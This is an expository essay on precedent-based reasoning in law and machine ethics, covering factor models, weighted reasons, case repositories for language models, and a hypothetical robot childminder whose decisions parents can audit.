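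Precedents can also be used to make predictions directly. *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2023) describes a method that turns past cases into arguments for and against an outcome. It learns which features matter from decision trees, which are classifiers that sort cases by a series of simple questions. The method performed competitively with decision trees on the COMPAS data and on simulated legal data. The paper also compares three ways of handling conflicting cases: leave them in, delete both cases in each conflicting pair, or keep the majority outcome among cases with the same description.

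Some Dutch public bodies are interested in this kind of reasoning. The national police use a version of the result model to help staff classify web shops that may be fraudulent, with a person still involved in the decision. The Central Driving Licence Office, which decides whether people with conditions such as epilepsy are fit to drive, ruled out machine learning because it isn't transparent. Nouwens, Borg and Prakken (2024), in *An Application of Case-Based reasoning to Decision-Making in Dutch Administrative Law*, examined whether precedents could support its decisions instead. Each outcome recorded in an office like this is somebody's decision, unlike the outcomes in the COMPAS data. If two records conflict, officials either treated comparable drivers differently or relied on an unrecorded fact.

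## Can a machine learn moral judgment one decided case at a time?

Researchers in machine ethics, who try to build machines that behave in ethically acceptable ways, share the Dutch driving licence office's worry that machine learning isn't transparent. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, describe the field as integrating moral philosophy into an agent's decision-making. This requires someone to put moral information into a form a machine can use.

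Designers can write moral judgment down as rules. In 2007 Jean-Gabriel Ganascia did this for rules about lying, using a logic programming language. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) requires such systems to be able to explain their output in the form "I generated this output because x, y, z", and a program built this way can do so. But its designers have to foresee every way circumstances might matter. Someone who programs a machine childminder to keep children indoors when it rains has to anticipate cases such as a friend visiting, a child having a fever or a fire in the kitchen.

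The designers can instead train the machine on examples. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) describes a system by Noothigattu and colleagues that learns a society's preferences from data on people's ethical decisions and aggregates them to decide new cases. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (2024), Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit write that Delphi, a neural network trained on moral judgments in everyday language, generalises impressively to new situations. They add that nobody can tell exactly what moral information such a system has learned, or how to make its decisions intelligible.

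### A robot that keeps precedents

Canavotto and Horty proposed a mixture of the two in 2022, and have since worked on it with the philosopher Eric Pacuit. People decide particular cases as they come up and give a reason each time, rather than writing a code of conduct for the machine. The machine treats their decisions as precedents under the reason model. Canavotto's outline of the approach, in *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023), describes the resulting body of norms as "piecemeal, distributed, and responsive to particular circumstances", words Horty had used for the common law in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*. The norms grow one decision at a time, different people contribute to them, and nobody has to rule on a situation that hasn't happened yet.

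Their example is a robot childminder that Jack and Jo buy to look after Emma and Max in the afternoons. The children often ask to play in the garden. For simplicity, the robot recognises only four factors. A visiting friend and finished homework favour letting a child out, while rain and a cold count against it. The robot starts with no precedents.

| Afternoon | Child | For going out | Against | Result |
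|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emma | friend visiting; homework done | raining | The robot asks Jo, who says yes because a friend is visiting |
| 2 | Max | friend visiting | raining | The robot must let him out |
| 3 | Emma | friend visiting; homework done | raining; has a cold | The robot asks Jack, who says no because of the cold |
| 4 | Max | homework done | has a cold | The robot must keep him in |
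| 5 | Max | homework done | raining | No precedent settles it |

On the second afternoon, the robot applies the forcing test. Jo's stated reason, the visiting friend, is present again, and the only factor against Max is the rain, which Emma also faced, so Jo's decision settles the matter and the robot doesn't need to ask. On the third afternoon Emma has a cold, which Jo never had to consider, so the robot has to ask a parent. Jack's answer settles Max's request on the fourth afternoon, because the cold is present again and Max has nothing in his favour that Emma lacked.

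With two factors on each side, there are nine situations in which the reasons conflict. Jo's decision settles two of them and Jack's settles six, leaving only the one that arises on the fifth afternoon. The result model ignores the parents' stated reasons, so under it the same two decisions would settle only four situations, and the robot would have had to ask again on the second and fourth afternoons.

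A court has to decide the fifth afternoon's case, and it may rule either way. The robot can do the same, or it can ask. If it decides and stores the choice as a precedent, it has started making rules for the household. If it doesn't store the choice, Emma may be kept in tomorrow for a reason that didn't stop Max today. Asking avoids both problems but interrupts somebody at work. It is clearly the better policy where a mistake could hurt a child.

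The robot can also catch a parent's inconsistency. Suppose Jo rings later that week and says Emma must stay in because it is raining, although a friend has come round and nothing else counts against going out. The conflict test shows that this contradicts her decision on the first afternoon. The robot can remind Jo of that decision before storing the new one. She may then name a fact that makes the new case different, or decide she was wrong the first time.

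The serious weakness is in the list of factors. Suppose the rain on the second afternoon was a thunderstorm. The robot has no factor for thunder, so it detects only a child with a visiting friend and some rain, and Jo's decision about a drizzle requires it to send Max outside. It won't ask, because nothing on its list marks the case as new. Any parent would notice the thunder without having listed it beforehand. Under the proposal, the designers don't have to write the rules, but someone still has to foresee which facts could matter, and the robot has to recognise those facts when they occur.

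Canavotto presents the childminder as a possible application. It is a thought experiment and gives no evidence about how often a real robot would have to ask or how consistent parents' answers would be. The example also makes the job look easier than it is because it has only four factors. These produce nine conflicts, which a few answers can settle, whereas a list as long as CATO's would produce tens of millions of conflicts.

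### From the nursery to the road

Later papers address some of the difficulties a real household would cause. Canavotto's *Reasoning with Inconsistent Precedents* (2025) continues her work on case bases that already contain conflicts, as any family's would. Besides their paper on intermediate factors, she and Horty published one in 2023 on hierarchies of open-textured predicates, which are terms, such as "unwell", whose application to new cases no definition fixes in advance. A parent who rules that Max is too unwell to go out has decided both that he can't play in the garden and that his condition counts as unwell, and a robot could use the second decision when Max asks to go swimming.

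Horty also leads AXAIS, a project running from December 2024 to November 2028, with the logician Agata Ciabattoni of TU Wien, who heads it, and Cristinel Mateis, an AI researcher at the Austrian Institute of Technology. In *Acquiring and explaining norms for AI systems*, the Vienna Science and Technology Fund says the project will combine language processing, logic and legal reasoning to automatically translate large collections of norms, such as road traffic codes, into a form that AI systems can use and explain. The project also aims to derive complex normative information from simple decisions, the way lawyers argue from cases. The fund's description includes no results.

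Precedent may help even where the rules are already written down, as in traffic codes. Louise Dennis, whose group formalised the UK Highway Code, found that its rules often rely on norms they don't contain. One rule is to "be considerate to other road users". The code also separates what drivers legally must do from what they should do, and it permits some things that most people would think wrong, such as driving at night with the headlights off in a well-lit area. Translating the text into logic would not settle when pulling out in front of a bus is inconsiderate. People could decide that for particular manoeuvres and give their reasons, and the car could then be held to those decisions. It isn't clear from the fund's description whether AXAIS will use cases in this way.

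### Earlier programs that used ethics cases

In the 1990s, Bruce McLaren, a student of Ashley's at Pittsburgh, had already built two programs that applied the methods of HYPO and CATO to ethics. The first, Truth-Teller, compared two dilemmas about whether to tell someone the truth. For each dilemma, a user entered the people involved, their relationships, their possible actions, and the reasons for and against telling the truth. The program matched the reasons in the two cases and wrote a short comparison pointing out what the cases shared and where one gave a stronger reason to tell the truth.

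McLaren asked five professional ethicists to grade a sample of these comparisons as they would grade short answers by undergraduates. The program's comparisons averaged a little over six out of ten. Comparisons written by graduate students, which he mixed in with the program's, averaged about eight.

His second program, SIROCCO, dealt with engineering ethics. The US National Society of Professional Engineers has a board that publishes opinions on ethics cases, citing the society's code and the board's earlier decisions. A user described a new case to SIROCCO as a series of events in a restricted vocabulary. The program searched the stored cases for similar sequences and listed the parts of the code and the past cases that were likely to be relevant. McLaren compared these lists with the board's own citations. SIROCCO did better than standard text search, though its lists still often differed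 from the board's.

Neither program made decisions, because McLaren thought a person should make them. His programs helped people find and compare cases. That makes them easier to trust, but they are no use to a robot that must decide for itself what to do when a child is waiting at the garden door.

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson wanted machines that act on ethical principles. Their website, Machine Ethics, describes their method in four steps. They find cases in which people generally agree on the ethically preferable action, work out which features of these cases matter and which duties correspond to them, derive a principle that balances the duties when they conflict, and install the principle in a machine. An early version dealt with patients who refuse treatment. From four kinds of case, it derived the principle that a health worker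 should challenge the refusal if the patient's decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting the refusal would either cause some harm or lose a great benefit. The domain had only 18 kinds of case, and ethicists agreed with the principle's answers to the other 14.

Their general program, GenEth, describes each possible action by how far it satisfies or violates each duty, usually on a scale from −2 to 2. In an example from Alcaraz and colleagues, action A scores 1 for preventing harm to a patient and −1 for respecting the patient's autonomy, while action B scores −1 and 2. B is therefore two points worse than A on harm and three points better on autonomy. Suppose the ethicists prefer B. GenEth searches for the most general principle that agrees with the ethicists' preferences and never supports the reverse of one. It states that principle as limits on such differences.

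Worked out by hand, the most general principle that fits a single case is that an action is preferable unless it is at least three points worse on autonomy. That is far too permissive, because if two actions differed by a point, it would recommend each over the other. More cases are needed to tighten the limits until the principle stops contradicting itself. The reason model instead requires almost nothing after one decision and a little more after each new one.

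In 2018 the Andersons published a test of GenEth's principles. They asked five ethicists 28 questions each, and 123 of the 140 answers (88 percent) matched the principles. One of the ethicists worked on the project, and more than half of the questions came from cases used in training, so agreement on new cases with independent judges might be lower. The choice of cases also limits what the test can show, because a program trained only on cases where ethicists agree learns the part of morality that people find easiest and cannot use contradictory judgments. Alcaraz and colleagues point out that someone has to remove inconsistencies before GenEth's learning method works.

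### Estimating how much each reason weighs

Alcaraz and colleagues start from the common philosophical view that reasons have weights and the right action is the one whose reasons weigh more. In their model each reason counts for or against one option and has a default weight. Other facts can change that weight. An undercutter reduces it to zero, an attenuator lowers it and an amplifier raises it.

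The simple example used here concerns a piece of cake. A man has promised his mother he would eat it, and would enjoy it. His niece is hungry and would enjoy it too, but she stole a toy earlier that day, which counts against rewarding her. The weights of these reasons are assigned by hand.

| Option | Reasons and weights | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Eat the cake | promise 2, his pleasure 2 | 4 |
| Give it to the niece | hunger 3, her pleasure 2, theft −3 | 2 |

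So he should eat the cake. Then his mother sees the hungry child and releases him from the promise, which undercuts that reason. It also turns out that the niece sincerely regrets the theft, an attenuator of weight 2, so the theft now counts for 1. Eating the cake falls to 2 and giving it away rises to 4. Either change alone would have produced a tie, and both options would have been permissible. (These totals simply add and subtract. Alcaraz and colleagues also define a version that multiplies and two mixed ones, all of which give the same answer here.)

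A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled loosely on natural selection, learns the weights. It keeps ten candidate solutions, each a complete list of weights between 0 and 5, and scores each list by how many past cases it gets right. In each of 100 rounds, it replaces 40 percent of the lists with recombinations of better ones and changes some weights at random. It returns its best list even if it gets some past cases wrong.

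Alcaraz and colleagues generated their test cases rather than collecting them from people. They built a random network of considerations with hidden weights, drew 500 cases from it, each with five options, and calculated the right answers. They trained the algorithm on 200 cases and tested it on the other 300. It was right about 90 percent of the time with 50 considerations in the network, and well above 80 percent with 100. The 200 training cases can be a tiny fraction of the possible ones, since a network of 50 reasons with no modifiers allows 2^50 cases, about a million billion. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, a November 2024 summary for another conference, gives an accuracy of at least 95 percent "under reasonable circumstances", which presumably means smaller networks.

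They also corrupted the training data by replacing some of the right answers with random ones. The table gives the percentage of test cases each version got right with 50 considerations. The last column gives that percentage without learning, when every consideration had a weight of 2.5.

| How weights combine | No noise | 10% noise | 40% noise | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 90.3 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 62.0 |
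| Multiplying | 92.1 | 93.4 | 92.6 | 69.1 |
| Mixed, first version | 94.7 | 94.6 | 94.7 | 72.6 |
| Mixed, second version | 94.6 | 94.3 | 94.2 | 72.5 |

Alcaraz and colleagues expected accuracy to collapse as the noise increased, but it hardly changed, so they ran the equal-weights test to find out why. The result means that much of the accuracy comes from the network itself, which records which facts bear on which options and which facts modify others. They put the contribution of the weights at 30 to 40 percentage points, but that seems to be the gap between the equal-weights score and a perfect score. Learning the weights actually added 22 to 28 points over equal weights.

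The algorithm was given the correct network every time, and only the answers were noisy, so these experiments don't test what happens when the network is wrong. In practice the network would have to come from experts, and two ethicists might well disagree about whether regret weakens the case against the niece or is a separate reason to be kind to her. The errors in the answers were also random, so they did not push the weights in any particular direction, as a prejudice shared by the people answering would.

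A more basic limit is that the experiments used weights of this kind to generate the right answers. They show that the algorithm can recover weights where they exist, but they can't show that moral judgment works this way, and some philosophers deny that reasons simply add up. Alcaraz and colleagues say that they haven't tested the framework on real-world data and that it isn't ready for use.

### What an ordering and a set of weights imply about new cases

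The television example shows how the two methods differ. Jo let Emma stay up, and Jack refused Max because of his homework. Here are two sets of weights that both reproduce those outcomes.

| | Nine or older | Chores done | Dinner unfinished | Homework unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Second set | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

With either set of weights, Emma's reasons for staying up total 4, against 2 for her dinner. Max's also total 4, against 7 for the reasons on the other side. Then seven-year-old Lucy, who has done her chores and left her dinner, asks to stay up. She loses 2 to 1 on the first set and wins 3 to 2 on the second. Both sets fit the past decisions perfectly, so Lucy's answer depends on which one the algorithm happens to find. A program using either set would give its answer without indicating that the parents' decisions left the question open. A program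 using the reason model would report that no precedent settles her case.

The two methods also use different evidence. Sam is ten and has neglected both his chores and his dinner. The second set of weights sends him to bed, although Jo has already said that being nine outweighs an unfinished dinner. The genetic algorithm learns only from outcomes, so its training data doesn't include her reason. Adding an imaginary child who is nine, has left her dinner and may stay up, as in the translation by Liu and colleagues, would fix this, because the second set would no longer fit the data. Lucy's case would still be open, since weights of 2 for age, 2 for chores, 1 for dinner and 5 for homework are consistent with everything Jo and Jack said and let her stay up.

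Weights have two advantages. They always give an answer, which matters when a machine can't wait for a ruling, and they let several weak reasons together defeat a strong one even if no one has ruled on that combination. If Max's match weighs 2, Emma's recital weighs 2 and the promise to the neighbour weighs 3, Jack should cancel on the neighbour. The reason model leaves the combination undecided until someone rules on it, which is safer if reasons sometimes combine in unexpected ways but inconvenient if they rarely do.

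Using weights also imposes a stricter standard of consistency. The decisions from the four evenings on which the parents' rankings ran in a circle are consistent under the reason model, but no set of weights can reproduce more than three of them. The genetic algorithm would return a set of weights that gets three right, and for the fourth child the robot would do the opposite of what a parent had decided on the same facts. This can't happen under the reason model, because a consistent case base always forces the earlier outcome when the same facts recur.

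A designer could get some of the caution of an ordering from weights by training many sets of weights on the same decisions and having the robot ask a parent whenever the sets disagree. The robot would then ask about Lucy, but it would still send Max out in the thunderstorm, because every set would be missing the same fact.

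## Can decided cases guide language models?

The robot childminder missed the thunderstorm because thunder wasn't on its list of factors. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, doesn't need a list. Jack could describe the afternoon to it in ordinary words, including the thunder. Its recommendation would then depend on how its developers had shaped its judgment. One method, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, uses written principles. A second model compares pairs of answers against the principles, and the developers use its choices to train the first. But principles such as fairness are vague, and a model interprets them based on the text it has learned from. Since 2023, researchers at the University of Washington have proposed using decided cases as well.

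### Collecting cases and judgments

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, set out a four-step process and tried parts of it on legal questions that people might ask a chatbot. They began with 33 "seed" cases, many of them posts from a legal advice forum on Reddit. In one, the owner of a mobile game company with millions of American users says the company sells user data and shows advertisements, and asks what its legal strategy should cover.

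In August 2023 they held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, who looked at the seed cases and five ways a chatbot could reply: warn the user about its content policy, refuse and recommend a professional, answer in general terms, answer with specific facts, or ask a follow-up question. The experts discussed which replies were appropriate and which features of the case affected their choice. For the game company, these included the states where it operates, whether its advertisers also collect data, and whether some players are minors. Feng and colleagues call such features key dimensions. Unlike a dimension in HYPO, a key dimension doesn't need to favour opposite sides at its two ends.

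OpenAI's language model GPT-4 then created more cases by changing one dimension at a time. In three versions of the game company's question, the advertisers collect no data, collect data without sharing it, or collect it and share it with the company. In the last step, members of the public rate each reply from 1 to 5 for how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question. They can also correct cases that make no sense.

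A finished entry is a case with ratings of the possible replies. It has something like the X and s of the reason model, but no R. The experts explained their choices in the workshops, but the public gives only scores in the rating task, so a later reader can't find out which feature of a case made a reply appropriate. Asking raters for their reasons would help. The work is also at an early stage. Feng and colleagues describe a process, but they did not train a model on the cases or measure whether the cases improve a model's answers.

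### Letting past decisions vote

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, did measure what past decisions add. Both had worked on the repository, and they revised this paper in December 2024. Their method has three steps:

1. Retrieve the 15 past cases closest in meaning to the new one. A program turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
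2. Ask the language model, for each retrieved case separately, whether the past decision is relevant to the new case.
3. Adopt the most common decision among the relevant cases. In a tie, the closest case decides.

They tried it on two tasks. In the first, a model decided whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit forums, and the right answer was what the moderators had done. In the second, it rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, and the right answer was the average rating from a particular group of people. For comparison, the same model also did the tasks using the forum's published rules or the guidelines written for raters. Ninety-five paid participants did the tasks too, some with cases and some with rules. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model and the participants each gained from using cases instead of rules.

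| Whose decisions were the right answers? | Gain for human participants | Gain for the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators of a forum on video games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Moderators of a forum on the coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Moderators of AmItheAsshole, a forum on personal conflicts | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| People who have seen toxic posts but never been a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
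| People who have been a target of toxic posts | 19.1 | 20.8 |

Past decisions evidently contain information that the written rules lack. But anyone deciding from cases has seen the moderators' own answers to similar questions, so this doesn't make cases better than rules in general. Chen and Zhang didn't test cases and rules together, though they expect the two to complement each other. Some of the results for human participants rest on very few comments. Participants judged comments in batches of ten, and the coronavirus forum had only one batch. The language model was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI has long since replaced.

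After choosing the relevant cases, participants also made a final decision of their own, which did not have to follow those cases. In the four groups where cases had helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions made from the rules. People did better when they had to follow the cases they had picked than when they treated them as examples. On AmItheAsshole, however, free decisions beat the rules by 20 points, while decisions bound by the cases did not.

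### Similar cases and binding cases

A court that follows the reason model also decides by past cases, but in a different way. The table compares the two methods when the case base is consistent.

| | Case law grounding | Reason model |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs from a past case | Text and decision | Factors, stated reason and outcome |
| Which past cases it considers | The 15 most similar | All of them |
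| Which of these count | Those the language model calls relevant | Those that conflict with the proposed decision |
| How they settle the new case | The most common decision wins | A single conflict rules a decision out |
| What happens if none counts | The most similar case decides | The decision maker is free |

The methods can disagree even when every past decision is sensible. Suppose the household has made three decisions about the garden. Emma could go out in the rain because a friend was visiting. On two other days a child had to stay in because of the rain, although the homework was done. Now it is raining again, Max has done his homework, and a friend is visiting. Each past case shares two facts with his. Chen and Zhang's instructions to their model define a past decision as relevant if the new case has some similarities to it, so the model may well call all three relevant. If it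 does, Max has to stay in by two votes to one. Under the reason model he must be allowed out, because the decision in Emma's case ranked the friend's visit above the rain, and the rain is the only reason to keep him in.

A careful language model might disregard the two refusals because no friend was visiting on those days, but the procedure does not require this or check whether the model's decision contradicts Emma's. The binding case might also be only the sixteenth most similar, in which case it would not be retrieved. Retrieving similar cases therefore does not guarantee consistency.

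Voting does have an advantage when the record contains mistakes, because other decisions can outvote an odd one. In the reoffending data, by contrast, a single woman's record forced the same outcome for thousands of people. Moderators who decide quickly probably make many odd decisions.

The last row of the table shows another weakness of case law grounding. The closest case decides even if the model finds none of the 15 relevant. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tests for a similar mistake. It uses 5,314 excerpts from US court opinions, each citing a case without stating its holding, and a model has to pick the holding from five candidates. In 1,670 of them, the researchers replaced the right candidate and added the option "none of these". The original wrong candidates are real holdings chosen for their similar wording, so a system that always picks the closest match would get all 1,670 wrong.

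### The wrong likeness

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) argues that training AI models to follow human values raises the same problem as telling judges how to decide future cases. He compares a model that has only the principle "be just" with one that has also seen decisions people consider just. Both rely on a general sense of the word, but the second model's behaviour should be easier to predict, since its developers chose the examples of how people apply it. Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, wrote the essay in 2024 and has since begun working with the Washington group.

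Caputo objects that examples don't determine what to copy from them. He takes an illustration from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in which a father takes off his hat before he and his son enter a church, to show the boy how to behave. The boy can't tell from the act alone which of its features matter. The Washington group deals with this by varying one dimension at a time. If people's judgments change when a game's players become minors, a model can learn that age matters. But it may also pick up a similarity that nobody varied on purpose, and covering every possibility would take too many cases to be practical. Caputo also objects that the experts chose the dimensions, which leaves out the views of everyone who didn't take part.

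He suggests the public choose the principles, judge examples of them, and explain their judgments. He also thinks formal work on similarity could help, and mentions mathematical literature on measuring how alike two things are by the features they share and lack.

A measure of that kind would not have helped Max, since all three past cases were equally similar to his. In the factor models, whether a difference matters depends on which side it favours, so the visiting friend distinguishes the two refusals, but Max's finished homework doesn't distinguish Emma's case. The stated reason also partly solves Hart's problem. If the father says he takes off his hat out of respect, the boy knows more about what to copy.

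Caputo comes close to this model when he proposes including cases where principles conflict, so that people can teach a language model which principles matter more. Their answers would form a priority ordering, provided they say which principle decided each case.

### Can language models find factors?

To use this formal account of similarity, a system has to turn a description in words into a list of factors. The best of Falakmasir and Ashley's classifiers missed about half the factors. Morgan Gray and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh have since tried language models. They used them in 2023 to identify known factors in descriptions of cases, and in 2025 to estimate how strongly factors apply. *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors* (2024) is about finding factors that nobody has listed yet, which the childminder could not do.

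Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, studied three small open models from Alibaba and Google. (This is Li Zhang of Pittsburgh, not Chen's co-author.) As a model reads a passage, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Zhang and Ashley trained simple classifiers for each of CATO's 26 factors to tell from the activations whether the passage contained the factor. In all three models, the best classifier for each factor scored a passage with the factor higher than one without it at least 99.8 percent of the time.

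That test is easier than it sounds. A language model wrote the passages, each two to four sentences long, to express one factor each. Two other models checked them, and Zhang and Ashley kept only the passages where the intended factor was confirmed. A person who checked 220 of these agreed with the labels on 217, but the unclear passages had already been removed. A classifier that only counted words and word pairs did nearly as well as the ones that used the activations. So the result shows that the activations contain information about the factors, but not that the models grasp the legal idea apart from its usual wording.

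Zhang and Ashley raise this question themselves. One factor is that others could learn the information by reverse engineering, and another is that the defendant did so. They also looked for a single internal feature that indicates each factor. For the smallest model, they list the same feature number for both factors. Perhaps that feature responds to talk of reverse engineering in general.

### Telling which differences matter

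Once a system has the factors, it must compare cases. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, tested six models from 2025 on CATO's method of distinguishing precedents. Each problem gave the factors directly, four for the new case and four for the precedent, so the models didn't have to find them in a text. A program worked out the right answers from fixed rules. There were 253 problems for each of three tasks:

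- List every difference that could be used to distinguish the precedent.
- Given one such difference and CATO's hierarchy of factors, say whether a lawyer could play it up and whether the other side could play it down.
- List all the significant differences, meaning those that one side can play up and the other can't play down.

| Model | Second task, percent correct | Third task, percent correct |
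|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.1 | 11.5 to 34.0 |
| Qwen3, reasoning version | 78.7 | 34.0 (the best) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.8 | 11.5 (the worst of the reasoning models) |
| Qwen3, version without reasoning | 30.0 | 0 |

All six models got every problem right on the first task. Scores on the third task were low partly because an answer counted only if the whole list was exactly right. Models also produced more reasoning text for wrong answers than for right ones, and GPT-5 produced 45 percent more on the second task. Newer models may well do better on both harder tasks.

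The reason model needs only the kind of comparison in the first task, together with the stated reason. The harder tasks matter when no precedent binds and a lawyer has to argue about which differences count. But even a system with a perfect score on 253 problems could still have an error rate of about one percent. At that rate, a system that compared each new case with 148 precedents would make one or two mistakes per case. The researchers marked the answers with an ordinary program, which makes no such mistakes.

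### Would the same facts get the same answer?

A model that finds a factor in one description should find it in any other description of the same facts. Zhang and Ashley varied the industry and style of their passages, but since word counts were enough to identify the factors, their results don't show that models do this. A direct test would be to give a model several accounts of one case, written by people on opposite sides, and compare the factors it finds in each.

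There are grounds for concern. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme that found models gave unstable answers to legal questions. The paper itself studies how far argument can sway a model acting as a judge. The model receives the facts, the legal issue, and arguments for each side written by another model, and is asked to decide as a US, English or Irish court should. Judges are supposed to listen to arguments, so some change in the model's decisions is proper. But an argument about how much a fact matters should not change the model's view of whether the fact is present.

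### Dividing the work

Language models seem better at reading than at reasoning through many steps, so one option is to have a model read the cases and a small program do the reasoning. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for credit card applications. The new application is a list of factors, but the old ones remain as ordinary text. A language model reads each old case, decides whether the new applicant's factors cover it, and, if so, lists which of those factors the old case contains. A program then computes the outcome, with more specific past cases overriding less specific ones.

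Suppose the bank rejected someone with a limited credit history, and approved someone with a limited history, insufficient income and long, stable employment. A new applicant has a limited history and a good relationship with the bank. The second case doesn't cover her, so the program follows the first and rejects her. The reason model would leave the bank free to decide either way, because her relationship with the bank is a new factor in her favour. The results differ because the program ignores which side a factor favours and always gives an answer.

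Fungwacharakorn and colleagues compared the combined system with a single prompt containing all the cases. Language models wrote the applications, using ten factors, and an answer counted as right if it matched what the program would give from the correct factors. The combined system did better only when the new application had many factors, and a single prompt was the better choice when there were few.

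For the childminder, a useful part of this design is that the model reads old cases again in the light of each new one. Together with the reason model, that suggests the following procedure:

1. The language model marks each factor on the household's list as present, absent or unclear, and quotes the words it relied on.
2. It names any other fact that might matter. A parent decides whether to add it to the list and which side it favours, and the model rereads the old cases for it.
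3. The program then proceeds as the childminder did before. It applies the forcing test, refers open cases to a parent, and runs the conflict test on each new decision.

On the afternoon of the storm, Max has a friend visiting, and Jo's decision about the drizzle would send him out. The model identifies thunder as a possible factor, Jack agrees that it counts against going out, and the model finds no thunder in the account of Emma's afternoon. The program now reports that the case is open, and Jack keeps Max in. This works only if the household has kept descriptions of its old cases as well as lists of factors, and if the model identifies the thunder.

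### Where the combination can fail

Small reading errors add up. If a model misses one factor in 20 and the errors are independent, it would miss at least one nearly a quarter of the time in a case with five factors, like *Mason*. If it also wrongly reported one in 100 of CATO's other 21 factors, more than a third of such cases would contain some mistake. Overlooking a reason against going out is the more dangerous mistake, because the program may then treat the outcome as forced and send a child outside without asking anyone, whereas inventing such a reason leads the robot to ask an unnecessary question. It would be safer for the model to mark doubtful factors as unclear and let the program check whether the outcome is the same either way.

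New factors create the opposite danger, because a model that could add them without approval could distinguish any precedent. Having a parent approve each one prevents this, but a tired parent may approve whatever the model suggests. Descriptions of old cases may also leave out relevant facts. If it thundered on Emma's afternoon and nobody wrote it down, the program will treat thunder as new and release Jack from a decision that should bind him.

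The program checks the factors, not the events behind them. If Emma says that her friend is visiting and Max says that some boy from school is at the door, the model may record a visiting friend only for Emma, even if both visitors are friends. The two decisions would still pass the program's consistency check. Children would also soon learn which words get them permission to go into the garden.

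Finally, the program gives no answer in open cases, which are the great majority when the list of factors is long. If the robot can't wait for a parent, the language model has to decide alone. Case law grounding could suggest a decision, since the most common decision in similar cases matched moderators better than the rules did, and the program could reject any suggestion that contradicts a precedent. But the model would have to choose among differences that no one has ranked, and in the tests on CATO's factors the best model identified the significant differences only a third of the time.

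## Can such decisions be audited, and what does being bound cost?

When no precedent settles a case and no parent answers the phone, the robot childminder has to choose by itself. Jo will want to check its choice that evening, and how much she can check depends on what the robot recorded. Suppose the household has three decisions about the garden on file.

| Decision | For going out | Against | Answer and stated reason |
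|---|---|---|---|
| Drizzle (Jo, about Emma) | friend visiting; homework done | raining | Yes, because a friend is visiting |
| Cold (Jack, about Emma) | friend visiting; homework done | raining; has a cold | No, because of the cold |
| Storm (Jack, about Max) | friend visiting | raining; thunder | No, because of the thunder |

A week later there is another storm. Emma has finished her homework, a friend is visiting, and she asks to go out. The robot can't reach Jo or Jack, so it keeps her in.

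### A sample record

| Entry | What the robot stored |
|---|---|
| Request | Emma, Thursday, 4.10 pm: may she play in the garden? |
| Factors for | friend visiting ("Priya's here"); homework done ("I've finished my maths") |
| Factors against | raining ("it's only rain"); thunder (microphone, 4.08 pm) |
| Factors checked and absent | has a cold |
| Other facts that might matter | none noticed |
| Effect of the drizzle decision | a refusal can't cite the rain alone |
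| Effect of the cold decision | none, because Emma has no cold |
| Effect of the storm decision | a yes can't cite the friend alone |
| Was the robot free? | yes, it could give either answer |
| Answer and stated reason | no, because of the thunder |
| Who decided | the robot; neither parent answered |
| New rankings | {homework done} and {friend visiting, homework done} each rank below {thunder} and below {raining, thunder} |

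With two factors for going out and three against, there are 3 × 7 = 21 situations in which the reasons conflict. The parents' three decisions settle 16 of them. The robot's refusal, the last entry, settles four of the remaining five, because thunder now outranks every factor that favours going out. This general rule about thunder came from a single decision, made on a Thursday when nobody answered the phone.

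### What a program can check

Jo doesn't have to trust the robot's account of the precedents. A separate program can recompute it in four steps:

1. Thunder is among the recorded factors and counts against going out, so the robot could cite it.
2. Only the drizzle decision went the other way. The friend, Jo's stated reason, is here again, but there was no thunder that afternoon, so the two decisions don't conflict.
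3. No precedent meets both conditions of the forcing test, so the robot really was free.
4. The four new rankings follow from the facts and the stated reason, and no earlier decision had already made them.

The program has to run these checks on the case base as it stood on Thursday. If someone has since deleted the drizzle decision, the robot will appear to have been free to cite the rain alone. The household therefore needs dated entries that nobody can change or delete.

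Forced decisions need checking too, because a correct decision can still add a new norm to the case base if it cites a different reason from the precedent's. A forced decision that repeats the precedent's reason adds no rankings, since the precedent already ranked that reason above every opposing factor in the new case. But suppose the facts of the drizzle afternoon recur exactly, and the robot lets Emma out, as the precedent requires, but cites her finished homework as the reason. The new record ranks finished homework above the rain, which neither parent ever did. A program can detect this by looking for new rankings in any record marked as forced.

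### What the record leaves open

Jo can't tell from the record whether the robot found the right factors. For example, Priya may have been on a video call. Language models do miss or invent factors, and the quoted words help only if they fairly represent what happened. If the recording were kept, a second reader who hadn't seen the robot's list could make their own list to compare with it.

The entry "none noticed" is the hardest to verify. If the wind had blown down the garden fence and the robot had failed to notice, its record would look the same. Jo would find the omission only if she knew about the fence from somewhere else.

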